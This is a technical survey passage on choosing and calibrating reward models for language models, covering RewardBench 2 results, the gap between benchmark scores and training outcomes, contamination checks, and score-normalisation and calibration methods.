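Leading models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to win three comparisons instead of one. INF-ORM won 95.1 percent of single comparisons on the first benchmark, so if errors were independent, it would win all three 86 percent of the time. It scored 76.5, so the new prompts are probably harder as well.

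These are some of the scores, with the date of the work that reported each one:

| System | RewardBench 2 | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | June 2025 |
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion | 75.8 | June 2025 |
| INF-ORM | 76.5 | June 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) as a judge | 77.2 | June 2025 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, 8 billion | 84.1 | July 2025 |
| The same with extra data ("40M") | 86.5 | July 2025 |
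| Auto-Rubric with Qwen3-32B | 82.3 | June 2026 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 45.5 | September 2026 |
| Multi-Head ProbeRM, 8 billion | 69.5 | November 2026 |

A Stanford collection has results for 188 systems on Malik and colleagues' benchmark, which it classes as not yet saturated. Models that return a single score have improved slowly since mid-2025. When *Skill-RM* (2026) compared systems in June 2026, the best of these was still the year-old Skywork-Reward-V2, which scored 84.1. Recent gains have come mostly from systems that combine several kinds of check. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a combination of written criteria, an overall judgement and programs that test explicit constraints scored higher than Skywork-Reward-V2.

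Such systems often take more compute to run. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) is designed to avoid this by reading its scores from the internal vectors of a frozen language model. Its 4-billion-parameter version took a total of 1,351 seconds on four benchmarks, compared with 1,626 to 1,806 for ordinary reward models. A method that writes out its criteria took up to 60 times as long as ProbeRM on one benchmark.

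### Does a high score lead to better answers?

Malik and colleagues checked whether RewardBench 2 predicts the results of best-of-n. They used 113 reward models, both public ones and their own, with a wide range of scores. The generator was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained on example answers but not on preferences. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tasks:

- GSM8K and MATH, which test mathematics
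- HumanEval+, which tests programming
- BigBenchHard, a collection of reasoning problems
- PopQA, which asks factual questions
- IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions
- AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to open-ended requests

The researchers then graded each reward model's picks. Across the 113 reward models, the average result correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87.

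This is strong evidence that the benchmark separates good selectors from bad ones, but weaker evidence that it can rank models with similar scores. A correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained, and a wide range of scores makes a high correlation easier to reach, so a lead of one or two points between strong models means little. The test also used only one generator, and it mostly measured correctness, because six of the seven tasks have answers that can be checked.

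Among the individual domains, factuality scores correlated most strongly with the overall result, and mathematics scores predicted mathematics and programming results especially well. Scores for "focus" and "ties" predicted less, which is unsurprising because none of the seven tasks tests those skills directly.

Reinforcement learning gave different results. Malik and colleagues trained the same generator against 17 reward models and tested the resulting versions on nine tasks. Before this training, the generator averaged 54.1, and a version trained directly on the preference data averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models led to poor results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to averages of roughly 60.

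Several reward models with higher scores did worse, and some of the highest-scoring ones barely improved the generator. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on Llama Instruct, a relative of the Tulu generator with different later training, or when it was trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own base model. *CE-RM* (2026) notes a similar gap between benchmark scores and training results for generative judges.

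The best-of-16 results stayed correlated with benchmark scores despite these differences in origin. This is plausibly because best-of-n only chooses among answers the generator would write anyway. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the generator, and can push it towards text that the reward model scores inaccurately.

### An accurate model can be a poor teacher

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain another part of the contrast. They define accuracy as the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as their true quality. If it ranks every pair correctly, the answer it scores highest among n samples is truly the best one, so a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n.

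In reinforcement learning, the distances between scores matter as well as their order. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the generator's average, and the further above average they are, the stronger the push. If the likely answers score 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, the order may be perfect but there is almost nothing to push with. Razin and colleagues prove that the time $t$ needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount satisfies

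$$t \ge C \left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $p$ is the generator before training and $C$ depends on the desired increase, the maximum answer length and other details of training. If the variance of the scores is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The comparison only makes sense for scores on the same scale, since multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred.

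An experiment tested the theory by treating ArmoRM's scores as true quality. A second reward model kept ArmoRM's ordering, which made it perfectly accurate, but its scores were closer together. A 2.8-billion-parameter generator improved more slowly when trained with this model than with several less accurate ones. Early in training, one of the less accurate models worked better than ArmoRM itself.

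Low variance in the scores doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only their order. In ARGS, a larger β can make up for scores that are all shrunk by the same factor.

The proposition about best-of-n covers only perfect accuracy, which no public model has. Among imperfect models, it matters where the errors fall, and also whose answers the test contains. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from their own generator and answers from UltraFeedback, most of which other models had written. Then they measured accuracy on both kinds:

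| Training prompts with the generator's own answers | Accuracy on the generator's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Anyone who chose by accuracy on UltraFeedback would have picked the last model, which was the worst at ranking the generator's answers. A public benchmark has the same problem as the right-hand column, because its answers come from a fixed collection of models that may write quite differently from the user's own.

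### What Skywork-Reward-V2 shows about size

Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million public preference pairs and spent most of their effort deciding which to trust. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human decisions as examples. The team trained a reward model on these labels and collected more pairs like the ones it got wrong. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, language models and the reward models from the first stage filtered the remaining pairs.

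This left 26 million pairs. Liu and colleagues trained seven reward models on them with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. An eighth, labelled "40M", also learned from discarded pairs whose labels they had reversed. These are the July 2025 results, with two older models for comparison. The average covers seven benchmarks, and the RM-Bench column shows the hard comparisons only:

| Reward model | Average | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, hard |
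|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, 27 billion | 71.2 | 75.3 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 73.8 | 76.5 | 54.0 |
| V2, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| V2, Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 68.3 | 59.7 |
| V2, Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.8 | 75.5 | 67.9 |
| V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.8 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion, "40M" | 88.6 | 86.5 | 93.5 |

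The smallest model's average score was nearly as high as that of a model 45 times its size. It did better on five of the seven benchmarks but much worse on both versions of RewardBench. On RewardBench 2 it trailed by 14 points, about 8 of which came from the "ties" set, where it scored 34.0 against 81.8. It was also weaker on factuality, at 58.2 against 76.7, which is a more serious problem for best-of-n than the gap on ties. It was slightly ahead on mathematics.

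So better data can make up for a large difference in model size. But the four Qwen3 models were trained on the same pairs, and each larger one scored higher on every measure in the table.

Quantity alone did not explain the improvement either. In an experiment with an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs gave no gain over the small starting set, while about 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average. In a separate test of one round of labelling, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by only 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. The human labels therefore seem to be the most valuable ingredient, but the company has not released the dataset, so outsiders cannot examine them.

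### Reasons to doubt a high score

The first version of Skywork's earlier collection accidentally overlapped with RewardBench, so the company removed 4,957 pairs to make version 0.2. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, the reward model researcher Zhilin Wang (2025) found the second series' results suspiciously good because the "40M" model led on every benchmark, even though scores on different benchmarks are only weakly correlated. For example, the correlation between PPE's human votes and RewardBench 2 across models was only 0.03.

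Wang devised a test with JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs. Its 154 knowledge questions tell the model to repeat the letter of its final choice five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted that instruction and the repeated letters from the answers, which still contained the choice itself. A reward model that judges the content should score about the same as before:

| Skywork reward model | Original | After the deletion | Drop |
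|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama, 8 billion, "40M" | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama, 8 billion | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Version 0.1, Llama, 8 billion | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Version 0.2, Llama, 8 billion | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The "40M" model lost 21 questions, while the others lost 7 to 9. It also fell behind the standard V2 model, which suggests that its extra training pairs taught it something about the benchmark's format. Wang accepts that one altered template on 154 questions can't prove contamination, but the result is a good reason to prefer the standard version, which held up as well as the older models. The RewardBench 2 results are also somewhat reassuring, because that benchmark came out only a month before the V2 series, which left little time to tune for it.

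Wang also objected that the release contained no test of the models in actual use. The paper now includes reinforcement learning experiments and a human evaluation.

Public reward models can also be weak in particular domains, such as precise instructions. In June 2025, those that return a single score got at most 45 percent on that part of RewardBench 2. The standard V2 model later reached 66.2, but many systems still do poorly. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports 55.0 for a judge that can use tools, against 41.9 for the best other judge tested. For rules like "avoid the letter u", a few lines of code are more reliable than any of these models.

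Creative writing is harder to assess because RewardBench 2 hardly covers it. Its "focus" domain includes writing requests, but the wrong answers there are off topic, so a reward model can reject all of them without being able to tell a lively story from a dull one.

The base model also affects how a reward model performs and what it favours. The Llama and Qwen3 versions of V2 have the same number of parameters and the same training pairs, yet they differ by 6.5 points on average and by 16 on the hard part of RM-Bench. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, small ones built on Qwen 2.5 were better at mathematics than 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined ten public models, four based on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3, and traced value biases back to the base models. *Better Reward Models Are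 Not Always Less Biased* found that a higher benchmark score does not guarantee less social bias.

Shared training data matters when one reward model is used to check another, as in the WebGPT experiments. INF-ORM would be a poor check on Skywork-Reward because both were trained on largely the same preference pairs and may make the same errors.

### A selection procedure

Practical limits rule out many reward models before any comparison of quality. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take about 1.2 gigabytes for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 16 for 8 billion and 140 for 70 billion. The licence has to permit the intended use. The model must also handle the language of the prompts and the length of the conversations. M-RewardBench tests reward models in multiple languages. NVIDIA specifies a limit of 4,096 tokens for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, while Skywork trained the V2 series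 on texts of up to about 16,000 tokens.

The next step is to shortlist three or four models by their scores on the benchmark domain closest to the task, rather than by overall average. Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench 2's creators, similarly recommended in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* that users look at the dimensions that matter most to them. For a mathematics tutor, the V2 model with 1.7 billion parameters is a reasonable candidate, since it scored 72.7 on mathematics against 69.9 for the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM. It would be a bad choice for catching invented facts, where it scored 65.8 against INF-ORM's 74.1. If the generator tends to use headings and bullet points, scores on the hard part of RM-Bench are also worth checking.

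Specialists may find a benchmark for their own field, such as *LegalRewardBench* (2026) for legal answers or *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) for long research reports. Users comparing generative judges with ordinary reward models should check that the benchmark presented each pair in both orders, as *LegalRewardBench* does. The order of the answers can bias a judge that is given both at once, but not a model that scores each one separately.

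The last step is a trial on the user's own generator, because the order of the candidates can change there, as it did for Razin and colleagues. A small pool is enough to start with:

1. Collect 200 typical prompts and have the generator write 16 answers to each, with the settings planned for real use.
2. Score every answer with each shortlisted reward model, and note its favourite for every prompt. Also pick one answer per prompt at random.
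3. Label only the picked answers, without knowing which model picked them. With four candidates this takes at most 1,000 labels instead of 3,200.
4. Compare the average quality of each model's picks with the others and with the random picks.

The random picks show how well the generator does without selection. If no reward model clearly beats them, none is worth running on this task.

A small difference between two candidates may be due to chance. Suppose model A's pick is right and model B's is wrong on 20 of the 200 prompts, and the reverse happens on 10. A leads by 5 percentage points, but if the two models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. The user can label more prompts, or choose the smaller model and use the saved computation for extra samples.

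## Putting scores on a common scale, 2019 to 2026

A reward model that picks well among 16 answers to one prompt can still use different score ranges for different prompts, and two equally good reward models can use unrelated ranges. The remedies are often called "calibration", a word with three meanings here. It can mean normalisation, which puts scores from different prompts or reward models on a common scale. It can mean making predicted probabilities match outcomes, so that answers given an 80 percent chance of winning win 80 percent of the time. It can also mean removing a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, which the next section covers. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a reward model can predict preferences with perfectly calibrated probabilities and still have an arbitrary offset in its scores for each prompt.

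### When the scale matters

Best-of-n with one reward model uses only the order of the scores for one prompt, so normalising them first is wasted effort. Other uses depend on more than the order:

| Use of the scores | What can change without affecting the result |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n with one reward model | Any increasing transformation, even a different one for each prompt |
| Steering or resampling on one prompt | An offset, but not a factor unless β changes to compensate |
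| Adding two reward models' scores for one prompt | An offset for either model, or a factor common to both |
| Comparing two generators' average scores on the same prompts | An offset for each prompt, or a factor common to all prompts |
| Giving more samples to the prompts that would gain the most | An offset for each prompt, or a factor common to all prompts |
| One acceptance threshold for every prompt | Only a transformation of every score and the threshold together |

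The threshold requires the most consistent scale across prompts, because it compares a score with a fixed number instead of with another score for the same prompt. Averages require less consistency, but a scaling factor that varies between prompts still distorts them. If scores spread ten times as widely on programming questions as on poems, the programming questions will largely determine which generator has the higher average.

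### One shift and scale for all prompts

The oldest method treats all prompts alike. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, scored the starting generator's answers to many prompts, and then shifted and rescaled the reward model so that these scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

$$r'(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y) - \mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation over all prompts and answers together. In some of their reinforcement learning runs, they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a new random last layer. The training subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting generator, and a fixed reward scale kept the balance between reward and penalty the same after each retraining. In steering, a fixed scale likewise lets a user set β once and keep it when swapping reward models.

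This method needs only a sample of scored answers, but it doesn't remove the differences between prompts, which inflate $s$. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, and the prompts' averages vary with a standard deviation of 3. The overall standard deviation is then $\sqrt{1+9}$, or about 3.2, so normalising shrinks a one-point lead to 0.32. If a second reward model has the same spread within prompts but no differences between their averages, a one-point lead stays at 1. Adding the two models' normalised scores would wrongly give the second about three times as much influence on the choice of answer.

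*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) describes a variant that takes the mean and standard deviation from the current training batch. An answer's score then also depends on the other prompts in the batch.

### Subtracting a reference score

Stiennon and colleagues, as described earlier, shifted all scores by one constant so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. A stronger version subtracts the score of each prompt's own reference answer:

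$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - r\big(x, y_{ref}(x)\big)$$

Subtracting the reference's score from the answer's score cancels the arbitrary offset, which is in both. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if $r'$ is this difference, $\sigma(r')$ is the probability that a judge prefers the answer to the reference. A difference of 0 means a 50 percent chance, and a difference of 2 means an 88 percent chance.

Subtracting a reference answer's score requires a reference for every prompt, and the references need to be about equally good. If one prompt has an expert's answer as its reference and another has a careless one, a score of 0 represents very different quality on the two prompts. Any error in the reference's score also shifts the scores of all answers to that prompt. Averaging the scores of several answers from the generator reduces this error, but a score of 0 then means that an answer is typical of that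 generator. Subtracting this average can also discard useful information, since Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that it made selection across prompts worse.

### Z-scores and what they lose

The per-prompt z-score goes one step further and also equalises the spread. With $\mu(x)$ and $s(x)$ as the mean and standard deviation of the scores of several answers to prompt $x$,

$$z(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y) - \mu(x)}{s(x)}$$

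This removes both an offset and a factor, whatever they are. However, it also removes any sign that all the candidates are bad. The table below gives invented scores for three prompts, measured from the score of an acceptable reference answer, so that negative numbers are worse than acceptable:

| | Scores above the reference | Z-scores | Chance that the best one beats the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
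| Prompt 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 95% |
| Prompt 2 | −3, −4, −5, −6 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 5% |
| Prompt 3 | 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 51% |

A z-score threshold of 1 would accept the best answer to each prompt, including one that a judge would almost certainly reject. The four answers to prompt 3 are practically equal and their differences are probably noise, but the z-score makes these differences look as large as the ones on prompt 1.

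Small samples also limit how high a z-score can go. If one of four answers scores higher than the other three, and those three tie, its z-score is $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, however large its lead. No answer among n can have a z-score above $\sqrt{n-1}$ if $s(x)$ is calculated from the same n answers, dividing by n. A brilliant answer can therefore get the same z-score as a moderately good one unless the mean and standard deviation come from a separate, larger sample.

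### The CDF value

The CDF value from the section on best-of-n, the share of the generator's answers that score below a given one, avoids distances altogether. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, call it the calibrated reward, and estimate it by drawing K answers $z_1, \dots, z_K$ from the generator:

$$\hat{C}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} w(y, z_i)$$

where $w$ is 1 if $y$ scores higher than $z_i$, ½ if they tie and 0 otherwise. Because the formula only compares scores, any increasing transformation leaves it unchanged. The CDF values of the generator's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, apart from ties. The average also has a simple meaning, since the average CDF value of another generator's answers is the share of comparisons they would win against this generator, as judged by the reward model.

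The estimate needs many samples. According to a bound in the paper, with probability at least $1-\delta$ no answer's estimate is off by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2K}}$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.34 with 16 samples, 0.14 with 100 and 0.04 with 1,000. It covers all answers at once, so the error for a particular answer is usually smaller. With 100 samples, the standard error for an answer at the median is 0.05. At the top of the scale, every answer that scores higher than all 100 samples gets a value of 1, whether it belongs to the best 1 percent or the best 0.01 percent. A later section covers methods that model this tail.

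Balashankar and colleagues used the CDF value for reinforcement learning, with K = 100. They plotted scores against ranks for 10 prompts, found that the relationship differed between prompts, and called this miscalibration. It is miscalibration only in the first sense, because a reward model with perfect Bradley-Terry probabilities would also fail this test unless its scores happened to be evenly spread.

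Training on the CDF value gave higher win rates on helpfulness and harmlessness than the other methods they tried at the same KL divergence, and similar win rates on summaries. They then adapted the reward for generators that would be used with best-of-4 after training. Because only the best of the four answers is used, they replaced the CDF value $u$ with $e^{10u}$, so that going from 0.9 to 1 raises the reward about 55 times as much as going from 0.5 to 0.6. Win rates after best-of-4 were up to 3 percent higher than those of the best earlier method on helpfulness, and up to 8 percent higher on summaries. The judge was a larger reward model that agreed with human labels about 77 percent of the time.

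Like the z-score, the CDF value does not measure absolute quality. An answer that scores higher than 90 percent of a generator's outputs gets 0.9, even if the generator is very poor. The value must also be estimated separately for each generator.

### Adding two reward models

The choice of method can change which answer wins. Suppose that reward models A and B measure two different qualities, and that each scores the same four answers. Ranks run from 1 for the lowest score to 4 for the highest:

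| Answer | Score under A | Score under B | Sum of scores | Sum of z-scores | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3.1 | 11 | 7.9 | −2.42 | 2 |
| Second | −2.0 | 18 | **16.0** | 0.74 | **6** |
| Third | −1.2 | 17 | 15.8 | **1.04** | **6** |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 12 | 12.4 | 0.65 | **6** |

Adding the raw scores picks the second answer, mostly because B's scores span 7 points and A's span 3.5, which unintentionally gives B about twice as much influence. Adding the z-scores gives the two models equal influence and picks the third answer, which is second-best under both. Adding the ranks treats a 1-point lead under B the same as a 5-point lead and produces a three-way tie. With only four answers, CDF values estimated from those same answers would also produce a tie.

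The fourth answer shows a weakness of the z-score sum. It is nearly the worst under B, but its excellent score under A offsets this, so its total is almost the same as the second answer's. This may be acceptable if the two qualities are clarity and elegance. But if B measures safety, most people would not want an answer's great helpfulness to make up for its danger.

### Log-sigmoid scores

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a transformation with this problem in mind. They call an answer good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of that is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r_{ref}(x))$, where $r_{ref}(x)$ is the reference's score or some other baseline for the prompt. Now suppose the aim is to draw answers from the generator $p$ on the condition that they are good. By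 Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x, \text{good}) \propto p(y \mid x)\; \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{ref}(x)\big)$$

The tilted distribution $p^*$ from the section on token-level steering has the form $p(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r}$. At β = 1, the two match if the reward is

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{ref}(x)\big)$$

$u$ rises almost one point for each point of $r$ well below the baseline and is nearly flat well above it. If two answers would beat the reference 99 and 99.9 percent of the time, their raw scores differ by 2.3 points. Steering with raw scores at β = 1 therefore multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten, although a reader would hardly notice the difference between the answers and a reward model is unlikely to measure it reliably. Steering with the transformed score raises that relative probability by only 1 percent.

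For two reward models, the transformed scores add up to

$$\log \sigma_A + \log \sigma_B = \log(\sigma_A\, \sigma_B)$$

with $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ as the chances that the answer is good by each standard. If the two judgements are independent once the prompt and answer are given, the product is the chance that the answer is good on both counts. This is why a high score on one quality can't make up for a very low score on another: no probability exceeds 1, so the product is never larger than the smaller factor.

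Wang and colleagues give an example in which one answer beats the reference 90 percent of the time on both qualities, while another manages 45 percent on one and 99 percent on the other. The raw scores have equal sums, but the products are 0.81 and 0.45. Applied to the four answers above, with each model's median score as the baseline, the method gives:

| Answer | Good under A | Good under B | Good under both | Sum of log-sigmoid scores |
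|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 3% | 1% | −5.23 |
| Second | 40% | 97% | 39% | −0.94 |
| Third | 60% | 92% | 55% | −0.59 |
| Fourth | 88% | 8% | 7% | −2.71 |

It picks the third answer, as the z-scores did, but the fourth now falls far behind.

The baseline takes the place of a weight. Lowering it for one quality makes that quality easier to satisfy, so the others affect the outcome more. For a single reward model, Wang and colleagues recommend the 85th percentile of the generator's scores on the prompt, a level the generator can reach but usually doesn't. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". Sampling many answers to every new prompt would take a lot of computation, so they sampled 64 answers per training prompt and trained two small models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They calculated percentiles from these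 predictions by assuming the scores follow a normal distribution.

They tested the sum of transformed scores using best-of-n sampling, with n up to 191, a small PaLM 2 generator, and two 220-million-parameter reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. An answer won if larger reward models scored it above the generator's median on both qualities. The sum of transformed scores won more often than the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. The result is believable, but the definition of a win matches exactly what the method is designed to achieve, and the larger reward models were trained on the same preference data as the small ones.

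In reinforcement learning, the transformation also helped with a single reward model. It reduced how often answers were formatted as lists or told people to consult a professional, both of which had raised the raw score. Neither part of the formula improved performance alone. Subtracting the baseline had no effect, and applying the log-sigmoid made performance worse because an arbitrary offset then determined where the curve flattened.

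Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If two reward models measure nearly the same thing and both give an answer 60 percent, the product of 36 percent will be far too low an estimate of the joint probability. With only one reward model, the transformation doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks, because log-sigmoid is an increasing function.

### From score differences to probabilities

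The log-sigmoid method also assumes that one point of score equals one unit of log odds. Training is meant to achieve this, but doesn't guarantee it on new data. In the example, model B's highest and lowest scores are 7 points apart, which implies that a judge would choose the better answer 99.9 percent of the time. Human judges are rarely that consistent. If B is overconfident, its scores should be divided by some number, and the choice of number can change which answer is picked. Dividing B's scores by 2 makes even the raw sum pick the third answer, and dividing them by 4 makes it pick the fourth.

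Temperature scaling finds this number from labelled pairs that the reward model has not seen in training. It replaces the usual prediction with

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{T}\right)$$

and chooses the $T$ that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs. A value above 1 makes the predictions less confident. *CalArena* (2026), a large benchmark of calibration methods, describes temperature scaling as probably the most widely used. There is only one number to fit, so a modest set of pairs is enough, but the set has to contain some mistakes. If the reward model gets every pair right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero.

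It also helps to store raw scores instead of rounded probabilities. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the example of Jev, a decision model that rounds its probabilities to the nearest hundredth. In about three-quarters of cases, one option gets a probability of 1 and the others get 0, and changing the temperature cannot alter those probabilities.

Platt scaling adds a second parameter. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) writes it as $\sigma(az + b)$, where $z$ is the model's raw output in log odds. For pairs in random order, $z$ is the score difference and $b$ should be zero, because swapping the two answers must turn a probability of 0.7 into 0.3. Platt scaling is then the same as temperature scaling with $a = 1/T$. The extra parameter helps when the labels apply to single answers, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable". But a single $b$ can't correct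 offsets that differ between prompts, so it makes sense to subtract a reference score first.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. As *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) explains, it fits a rising step function by pooling neighbouring groups whose order is wrong. If four groups of pairs, sorted by score difference, have success rates of 55, 62, 60 and 75 percent, the middle two are out of order, so the method pools them and, if they contain equal numbers of pairs, gives both 61 percent. It can follow a curve of any rising shape, but it needs more data, and each flat step gives different inputs the same probability. These ties are harmless when reporting a probability but make it harder to choose between answers.

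*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) points out that two models' confidences are comparable once both are calibrated. Its calibration fits carried over from validation data to test data of the same kind, but a fit on chat questions may be wrong for legal ones.

### Measuring the error

Calibration describes groups of predictions. A single prediction of 80 percent can't be shown to be right or wrong by one outcome, so the usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins:

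$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\, \big|\, \text{actual rate in bin } b - \text{average prediction in bin } b\, \big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. These are invented results for 1,000 pairs, where each prediction is the chance that the higher-scoring answer wins:

| Bin | Pairs | Average prediction | Actual wins | Gap, in points | Prediction with T = 2 |
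|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 52% | 3 | 53% |
| 60–70% | 150 | 65% | 59% | 6 | 58% |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 66% | 9 | 63% |
| 80–90% | 250 | 85% | 72% | 13 | 70% |
| 90–100% | 300 | 96% | 81% | 15 | 83% |

Weighting each gap by its group's share of the pairs and adding the results gives an error of 10.75 percentage points (0.3 + 0.9 + 1.8 + 3.25 + 4.5). The reward model is overconfident in every group. Dividing its score differences by 2 reduces the error to about 2 points for the same groups.

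A reward model can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If the answers in each pair come in random order, a model that predicts 50 percent for every pair is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish better answers from worse ones. The measured error also depends on the number of bins and where their edges lie.

### How well calibrated public reward models are

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured this error for the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones (they left out the "ties" set). The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to four options gives answer $i$ the probability

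$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{r_j}}$$

The paper's appendix omits the exponentials from this formula. Without them, the formula would not work for negative scores, so anyone repeating the measurement should check that step. Thies and colleagues sorted the probabilities of all four answers into ten bins and compared them with how often those answers were right.

Reward models with lower calibration error tended to have higher benchmark scores. The link was strong, most of all for the overall score. Among the domains, it was stronger for "focus" and safety than for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small error can make a mathematical answer completely wrong, so confidence is less reliable in that domain.

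Part of the link between calibration and accuracy may come from how calibration error is calculated. Suppose a reward model choosing among four answers is always almost certain of its choice and is right a share $a$ of the time. A quarter of its predictions are then near 1 and miss by $1-a$, and the rest are near 0 and miss by $(1-a)/3$. The calibration error is $(1-a)/2$, or half the error rate. A leaderboard full of overconfident models would therefore show a close link between calibration and accuracy even if no model's confidence indicated when it was likely to be wrong. The test also measures only correctness, so it doesn't show whether a prediction of 70 percent matches the share of people who would prefer an answer.

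Another approach gives the score an absolute meaning during training. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used no preference pairs. They took 186,000 answers from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and had a language model sort the users' reactions into four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. Their reward model predicts the chance that a reaction lies above each of the first three levels, and its score is

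$$R = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(\text{level} > k)$$

Every score lies between 1 and 4 and is meant to have the same meaning on every prompt. Peng and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to half of the normal comparisons in RM-Bench and tested it on the other half. The calibration error was 2.76 percent, compared with 8.81 percent for ArmoRM. Since the fit and the test used the same benchmark, the error on a user's own prompts would probably be higher. Score differences also helped in deciding when to trust the model. About half of the pairs had a difference above 0.2, and accuracy on those was 87 percent.

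The WildReward paper also tested the common scale directly, using 948 conversations that the model had not trained on. The test measured how often a well-received answer scored above a badly received answer to a different prompt. WildReward did much better than reward models trained on preference pairs, but it had an advantage because the test labels came from the same procedure as its training data.

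*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) stays closer to ordinary preference training. Its reward model predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale and learns from preference pairs, some of which are also labelled "good", "normal" or "bad". Adding these labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on model size, so the absolute scale did little harm to the model's ranking ability.

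### Learning whether an answer is acceptable

Another option is to ask the judges a different question. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, let them reject every answer, a choice that economists call the outside option. They fix the score of rejection at zero. If a judge sees answers 1 to $J$, the chance of choosing answer $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

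and the 1 in the denominator belongs to the outside option. With two answers that score 1 and −1, the judge chooses the first 67 percent of the time, the second 9 percent, and neither 24 percent. Adding 100 to both scores would now change the predictions, because nobody would ever choose "neither". The data therefore determine the offset. A positive score means that a judge would accept the answer more often than not if it were the only one on offer. What counts as acceptable can vary with the prompt, so a factual question may have a higher bar than a request for a story.

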